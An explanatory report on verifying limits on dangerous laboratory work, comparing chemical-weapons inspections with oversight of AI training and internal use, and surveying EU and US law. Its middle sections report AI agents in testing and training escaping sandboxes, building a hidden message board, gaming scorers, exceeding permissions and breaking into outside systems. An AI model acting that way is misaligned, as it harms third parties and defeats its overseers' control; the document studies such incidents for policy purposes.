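# Verifying limits on dangerous laboratory research: chemical weapons inspections and AI training

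## What laboratory limits are and why they need checking

A laboratory limit is a rule about what people may make or do inside a laboratory, even if nothing ever leaves it. Governments have set such limits for chemists who handle nerve agents, the poisons in the deadliest chemical weapons. They have set far fewer for companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of the rules for these companies apply only once they offer a model to outsiders. If a chemist makes a few grams of nerve agent to test an antidote, or a company trains a model it never sells, what may an outsider know about the work in each case, and what may an outsider forbid?

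Lau, Enright and colleagues (2023) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States tested whether a ring-shaped sugar molecule could trap and break down three nerve agents, as a step towards protecting people from poisoning. According to a caution notice in their paper, *Evaluation of 6-OxP-CD, an Oxime-based cyclodextrin as a viable medical countermeasure*, the laboratory may make and handle small quantities of the agents because it is accredited by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the worldwide ban. British government scientists do similar work at Porton Down, a defence research site run by Dstl, a government laboratory. Dstl's *The Truth About Porton Down* says that they make "very small quantities" of agents to develop medical countermeasures, and that much of the site's work is secret.

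Outsiders know a fair amount about Porton Down. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that OPCW inspectors visited its facility for the most tightly controlled chemicals in 2025. It also records that 11 organisations held licences to work with such chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and that only two of them could produce any. The report is public, but it does not reveal what the chemists at Porton Down are currently working on.

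Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force on 29 April 1997. The OPCW, which carries it out from The Hague, has 193 member states; the American non-profit NTI lists one more state that has signed without ratifying and three that have not signed. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, but they may make toxic chemicals, even nerve agent, for permitted purposes. Under Article II, in the OPCW's edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include research, medicine, industry and protection against chemical weapons. A few grams for work on an antidote would easily qualify, but a warehouse full of the same substance would not.

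Suppose the company uses its unsold model only internally, to write software and run experiments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that governments and the public cannot reliably find out which such models exist, what they can do, or whether staff follow the company's stated safety rules. Users complain about a model that is on sale, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but outsiders mostly learn about an internal model from what the company decides to tell them. Employees sometimes speak up, and some laws now require reports. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must show the regulator their trial plans before testing starts.

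### The stages of a model's life

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. In pretraining, a program starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text and other data. Post-training is further training meant to make the model useful or well behaved. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Here, a training run means any computation that produces or changes the weights, so both stages count.

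Staff then test the model. They may ask it questions or give it tools and a computer to use, so it may already be acting in the world at this stage. Internal use by the company's employees follows testing or overlaps with it. Release means making the model available to anyone outside the company, whether as a paid service or as weights to download.

Internal use has grown well beyond a trial period. Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI writes about 90 percent of the company's internal code. They also cite rival OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had met this goal. Models used internally often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research.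 An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot gets, such as permission to change experimental code or start a training run.

That last permission makes the sequence circular, because a model in internal use can help to make its successor. Internal use also doesn't always begin on a definite day. Kwon and Casper point out that a team may start by trying a model out and gradually come to depend on it, while others keep training it on the company's own data. A rule that applies "before deployment" may therefore have no clear deadline inside a company.

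A visitor to a large AI training run would mainly see a building full of specialised chips, joined by cables and using a great deal of electricity. The data, the code and the staff who decide what to run are harder to see. The run produces a new set of weights, which is a file. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, identifies the chips as the most promising thing to check. Large clusters of them are easy to detect and can be counted, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy, which makes them harder to track than chemicals, since a gram used in an experiment is no longer in the store cupboard.

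A second difference is that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). An inspector who finds undeclared sarin has found a violation, but one who finds chips still has to work out what they were used for.

### The argument for limits before release

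The case for reaching into the AI laboratory is short enough to set out in full.

1. Some of the harm an AI model can do may happen before its release.
2. Rules that begin at release do not reach that harm.
3. So governments must either make some rules begin earlier or accept the risk.

This conclusion does not favour inspections over other options, including accepting the risk. Accepting it would be sensible if harm before release turned out to be rare and mild, or if nobody could enforce a rule that applies before release without imposing too great a burden.

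Harm before release could be direct, if a model damages something during training or testing, an employee misuses it, or a thief takes the weights. *The Missing Half* (2026) studies one part of this, unsafe behaviour that arises during training itself. It tested eight models across ten categories of risk and judged the threat significant. It also acknowledges that the behaviour currently appears only under specific conditions, so its results are better evidence that the problem can occur than that it often does. The harm could also be indirect. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release, meaning that what a company does with its best models in private shapes which models the public gets later, and how soon. That seems right, but internal use can influence later releases without causing harm.

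Requiring a safety test before release gives a company a reason to be careful while building a model it plans to sell. But the requirement does little about models the company never means to sell, and the test comes too late for anything that goes wrong before it.

Recorded incidents, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, are part of the evidence on whether AI models cause harm before release. Incidents can prove that such harm is possible, but they cannot show how often it happens while companies control most of the information that becomes public. Legal texts show whether current rules cover such harm, at least on paper.

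The rest of the evidence bears on whether to adopt earlier rules or accept the risk. The history of chemical inspections tests whether outsiders can police laboratories at all, and a comparison with nuclear and biological treaties helps explain when states agree to let inspectors in. Measurements of computing power help determine whether a law could specify an amount of it, as the Convention does for chemicals. Technical experiments can show whether an inspector could check a training run that a company discloses. The main evidence on undisclosed runs is estimates of what satellites, power records or informants might reveal.

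### Correctness and completeness

Applying a rule at an earlier stage achieves little if nobody can verify that people obey it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and gives everyday examples such as airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking identities. AI is hard to verify even when nobody is hiding anything, because developers cannot yet reliably verify the inner workings of their own models. The Board therefore looks at things outside the model, such as how much computing power a company has and what the company uses it for.

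Nuclear inspectors split verification into two tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has a duty to verify the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare. A declaration is correct if it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. According to the IAEA (2013), verifying correctness should give assurance that nobody has diverted material from declared activities, and verifying completeness should give assurance that there are no undeclared activities. A tax inspector who compares a shop's receipts with its accounts is checking correctness. To check completeness, the inspector also has to find out whether the owner has a second shop, and the first shop's accounts may not help with that.

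According to an IAEA article, inspectors began by checking whether a state's first report was correct. This was easier than checking whether it was complete, which, according to the same article, they cannot do effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state. In 1991, the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995, its governing board reaffirmed that inspections should cover both correctness and completeness, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021).

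For AI, too, correctness looks like the easier problem. Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how an inspector could pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, rerun the training between them, and see whether the result matches the company's account. Checks of this kind don't help find a training run that is missing from the account. Kwon and Casper explain that regulators can get stuck here because they need information to show that a company falls under a rule, but may have no power to demand that information until they have shown it.

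### Declarations, thresholds and inspections

A declaration is a formal statement to an authority of what a site does, in what quantity and for what purpose. A tax return is a familiar example. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must submit declarations every year under Article VI, which the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes. For the most dangerous chemicals, they must declare planned activities as well as past ones. Britain, for example, submitted its plans for 2026 on 20 August 2025. An AI company could likewise declare a training run before starting it, which is the purpose of setting an earlier trigger for declarations.

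Thresholds determine who must comply with a rule. For example, travellers entering the European Union must declare cash of €10,000 or more. The AI counterpart is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty or a ban applies. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Thresholds spare small users the paperwork, but activity below them goes unchecked. Exemptions can also depend on purpose. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the worst agents for medical research doesn't have to declare it, but the exemption does not cover work for "protective purposes". Our chemist's work on an antidote could be exempt or not, depending on whom the antidote is for.

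A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site to check that its declaration is accurate. It does not imply an accusation. The OPCW carried out five in Britain in 2025, three of them at ordinary chemical plants, and all five ended without unresolved issues.

A challenge inspection is more like a hygiene inspector turning up at short notice at an unregistered garage after a neighbour reports someone for selling meals there. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students by a United Nations association, lists these inspections separately from the regular visits. They can take inspectors to any site, declared or not, so they are the Convention's most direct tool for checking that states have declared everything. But a member state has to demand the inspection, so it must be willing to accuse another state in front of all the others.

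People have begun to draft versions of these tools for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above one threshold. Runs between that threshold and a lower one would need inspectors' approval, and a technical body could ask for checkpoints during training and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a much lighter measure, in which a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the firm renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. This would catch a customer who forgot to file, but it would be less effective for a company that owns its data centres, because that company would be confirming its own notice.

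## What has happened inside AI companies before a model's release

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without any person telling them to. OpenAI's technical report describes the model behind most of the activity as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". A rule that takes effect at release would therefore never have applied to that model, though European law may have applied to it on other grounds.

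The models were working as agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and gave it a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters in its customers' versions. The dates below come from OpenAI's account.

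| Date (2026) | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Training | An agent with a task it cannot finish offline tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 12–13 May | Training | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, which becomes an improvised message board |
| 26 May | Training | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices the message board and some of the forbidden access |
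| 26–27 June | Testing | Agents gain administrator rights over the store; a security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Testing | The store crashes; OpenAI discovers the tampering, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Testing | Agents set up a new message board and get back online |
| 11–13 July | Testing | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Aftermath | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
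| 19–21 July | Aftermath | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it informs Hugging Face on 20 July and goes public on 21 July |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

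The agents had already worked out how to fake the test answers, so they were not looking for those. Their written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers reached by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an answer was reached.

### What happened in training and what happened in testing

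The intrusion took place during testing, but similar behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier and had already gone beyond leaving notes. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed login token to look for a file on the site. This was minor compared with the later intrusion.

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of recorded attempts from training and testing. In a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to access. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

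Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation, since the scoring system rewards a result and may not register how the model got it. One task asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, through an interface with no time setting. It took control of the machine and changed the time. Rewarding such behavior makes a model more likely to repeat it.

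Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspected early on that the key to what went wrong was that the incident started in a training run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says more cautiously that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in testing. This caution is reasonable because OpenAI's evidence is a trend within a training run, which is weaker than a comparison with the same model trained without those rewards. OpenAI also looked for the behaviour using monitors that it had improved with hindsight to catch this kind of conduct.

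The test was badly designed, with impossible questions and the filters off, and was arguably as much to blame for the outcome as the training. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join in. When OpenAI later ran the test with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

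The case supports the fairly modest claim that a model still in training can reach outside the company, and that training can strengthen unwanted behaviour for weeks before the people in charge understand what is happening. Such behaviour, which *The Missing Half* found in experiments, occurred here in a working company. Anthropic has had training lapses of its own. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some from the company's August 2026 risk report, including direct training on misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer does not want, during a production training run. None of this shows that the training would have led to an intrusion without the July test.

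The distinction affects when a rule should start to apply. A mandatory safety review between training and testing could have covered the July intrusion but would have come too late for the events of May.

### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the training episodes in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's research systems after 13 July. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI had responded properly.

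The reviewers could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the engagement. For example, it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others.

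Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This tested completeness, which is the harder of the nuclear inspectors' two tasks, although OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

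For their first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a much fuller set of 1,196. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" at that point. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the reviewers, though careful, would have published a less accurate account. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out.

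METR had less information when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

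In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic would give METR researchers further access, letting them use its internal systems much as staff do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

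METR had better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, which gives readers some idea of what they are missing. Chemical inspectors face a similar conflict between a host's secrets and the need for answers, but the Convention has rules for handling it, whereas here the company being reviewed decides what to redact.

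### The limits companies have set themselves

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and its judgement that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level.

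An outsider could check very little of this. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended, so nobody outside the company could have watched for it. Other work continued and presumably kept the chips busy, so even close monitoring of the data centres might not have revealed much. OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had reached the level that required a pause.

The second pause went further. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Again, the dates are OpenAI's own. Some of the safeguards it described would be easier to verify. For instance, a visitor could time a demonstration of its central system, which can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The demonstration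 would show that OpenAI can stop a training run, but not that it stopped the runs in September.

On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says that no incident prompted the delay. To confirm the delay, an outsider would need to know the original schedule and establish that no comparable run began before January. Plans can also slip for ordinary reasons, such as a late delivery of chips, and an outsider could not easily distinguish such a delay from one made for safety.

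People also disagree about how much the delay achieves. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

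Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more powerful. This promise applies directly to internal use, but it may be the hardest of these promises to check. Someone checking it would need the usage logs and a definite date on which the model counted as new, and would have to judge which experiments were capabilities research. A team studying why a model fails at long tasks, for example, might be doing safety work, capabilities work or both.

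Technical ways to confirm a pause could help with some of this, but for now the most likely witness is an evaluator inside the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Gyges doubts that METR can do the job because it is too small, its staff have social ties to the companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last objection seems the most serious. More staff would help with the first problem and stricter conflict-of-interest rules with the second, but a company may still withdraw a reviewer's access just when the findings become unwelcome.

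### Whether internal correction worked

A defender of the companies could find this reassuring, because after a model misbehaved, its developer disclosed the incident, invited outsiders in, fixed the weaknesses and slowed down, all without a government inspector. Some of the evidence supports this view. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents to the break-in, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like this one, and says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

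A heavy-handed inspection regime might also make companies less forthcoming. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in the future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the intrusion by cutting the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that the agents were involved. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

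OpenAI's disclosure was also not entirely voluntary, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI may well have gone public anyway, but we can't learn from this case what a company does when nobody else has noticed.

OpenAI also missed earlier chances to stop it. One team saw the message board in late May, and on-call staff traced suspicious activity to it on 27 June. The leaders handling the crash on 5 July did not grasp the board's significance, and testing resumed two days later. Internal correction worked badly until the damage was done, then reasonably well. The September pause could be read as either a failure or a success of that correction, since another research model had got online despite the new safeguards, but this time OpenAI stopped training.

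### How often such things happen

In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic has come closest to counting such incidents. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, after noticing a gap in its search while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found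 no other case as serious.

Four in 481 million is not a rate of escape, because the total includes many training and testing records in which the model may have had no way out. A useful rate would count only the occasions when a model had an opportunity to escape. Anthropic also used its own model to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the scan flagged, and the result covers only one company.

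The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 incidents from several developers. They include escapes from test environments, faked results and other conduct that users did not want, but only where somebody noticed and recorded it. If the number doubles next year, the cause could be that models have become more dangerous, that companies are running more of them, or that people are looking harder.

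The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release. Estimating how often this happens would require companies to also report their uneventful training runs and tests, and to let someone else check the count.

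## Which AI laws apply before a model is released

No law in the European Union or the United States requires companies to report every training run and test, but some rules apply before release. The EU expects some companies to notify it before they start a large training run, and California and New York have rules about models that only a company's own staff use. Release is still the main trigger in all three places, and much of what applies earlier depends on terms whose meaning is unsettled.

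### When Europe's rules begin

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds the components people need to use it, such as an interface. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the working test in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech would not qualify, however large its training run.

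Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against hackers and report serious incidents. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason.

These duties fall on a "provider", meaning someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a "commercial activity", whether paid or free. Selling access to a chatbot there counts, even if the seller is in California.

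A company that intends to release a model in Europe must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission considers that lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run and to include everything the company later does to the model, including post-training. Small experimental runs before the large pretraining run are not part of it.

*Article 52* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a duty to notify when developing such a model. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission wants them to estimate the total before pretraining starts and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. A company whose estimate is below the threshold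 must keep tracking the total, because post-training could still push the model above it.

This notification is the closest thing in current AI law to a declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it contains far less. It consists mainly of the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. The Guidelines do not require the provider to say where the chips are or what it wants the model for. If the Commission discovers a model that a provider should have reported, it can itself classify the model and fine the provider.

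A company that never intends to put a model on the market could argue that it is not a provider and so has nothing to notify. It might be right, depending on how a dispute about internal use is resolved.

### Whether internal use counts in Europe

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally. The argument against is based on the Act's wording. The Act applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", and putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, however, the Act mentions only placing on the market. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

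The case for including models used internally relies on Recital 97 of the EU AI Act. A recital is an explanatory note at the front of an EU law, which helps judges interpret the law but cannot override it. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this persuasive because serious internal use will nearly always involve a system, since a model needs tools, permissions and access to the company's code before it can do much work. Kwon and Casper make the same argument.

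However, Kwon and Casper do not discuss the exemption in the recital's next sentence. The duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the Commission's own examples are consistent with this, because they treat a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that *are* essential to such a product. An AI company whose staff rely on a model to write the code behind its chatbot would struggle to argue that the model is inessential. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that only runs experiments to help develop its successor.

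Under the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The most natural reading is that the exemption just before it does not apply to the largest models. If so, the argument for covering internal use is strongest for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which matter most here. It would still be odd for the coverage of internal use to depend so heavily on the word "always" in a recital.

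Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that using a model in the company's own business is a "commercial activity" on the market. He doubts it, because it strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". His better argument is that if internal general-purpose models were exempt, the Act could cover a company's weaker, specialised systems but not its most capable ones.

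Under the EU AI Act, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union", and nobody has settled what that requires. A company might try to stay outside the Act by letting only its staff in San Francisco use a model. But the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so it could still apply if the company sent the model's research results to an office in Paris.

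### Europe's exemptions for research

Two exemptions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 adds that any other system remains subject to the Act even if someone uses it for research.

The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up a production process is product-oriented research, which has different rules. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be scientific research, but a model that a company builds to speed up work on its next product would not. The comparison is sensible with regard to purpose, but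 REACH also limits quantity, and the AI Act's research exemption has no equivalent limit.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act is a bigger obstacle to regulating training. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The only exception to this exemption is testing "in real world conditions". Pistillo concludes that work done before internal use begins is arguably outside the Act.

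One way to reconcile this with a lifecycle that begins at pretraining is to apply the duties retrospectively. A company that eventually puts a model on the market must have managed its risks during training, while a company that never does so has no such duty for that period. This makes legal sense, but a regulator cannot tell during a training run whether the rules apply to it.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses the Hugging Face break-in as the test case and rightly warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. The result in that case would probably depend on whether OpenAI had already put its research model to use in the EU or was still only testing it. The Commission's Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

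### What the Commission can demand

Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. As Pistillo quotes it, signatories promise to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to proceed with a model's development or use only if they judge those risks acceptable. On paper, the Code can require a company to stop a training run. But Kwon and Casper point out that the company also defines which risks are acceptable.

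The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must describe how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop that model over the next six months. However, these details go into a Model Report, which is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that for a purely internal model, the Commission would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, plus reports of any serious incidents.

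The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these models, can demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model directly. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine companies that refuse or mislead the office up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

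Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may seek access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it for an evaluation, and may demand every level of access that employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. METR and Redwood Research had no comparable powers at OpenAI.

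The Commission can appoint outside experts for the work, but must first consider their independence, including any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the few organisations with the most experience, because they gained it through agreements with those companies. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures. The regulation gives keeping a model off the market as an example of such a measure, but does not mention halting a training run.

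These are real inspection powers on paper, but they apply only to general-purpose models within the Act's scope, so a company could respond to a request about an internal model by disputing that the Act covers it. The Commission would also need some reason to request information in the first place.

### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which has very similar provisions, followed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

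Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they require public transparency reports only when a developer deploys a model. But both also explicitly cover internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they handle catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", and send the state confidential summaries of those assessments.

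Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. Since internal use often grows gradually, a company could disagree in good faith with a regulator about when the duty began.

The summaries are due every quarter, though SB 53 lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. The state does not automatically receive the test results behind the summaries.

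California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. California's law, SB 53, has four categories of incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have had to fit the fourth category to count as an incident under SB 53.

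Each state has rules that the other lacks. New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years, so officials at least know which companies to contact. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The protection for employees may be more useful than the register, because internal models are hard to observe from outside the company.

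| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Size threshold | What a government receives before release | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developing a model for the EU market; possibly internal use | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk | Notification within two weeks; serious incident reports | Commission can demand access to the model, including weights |
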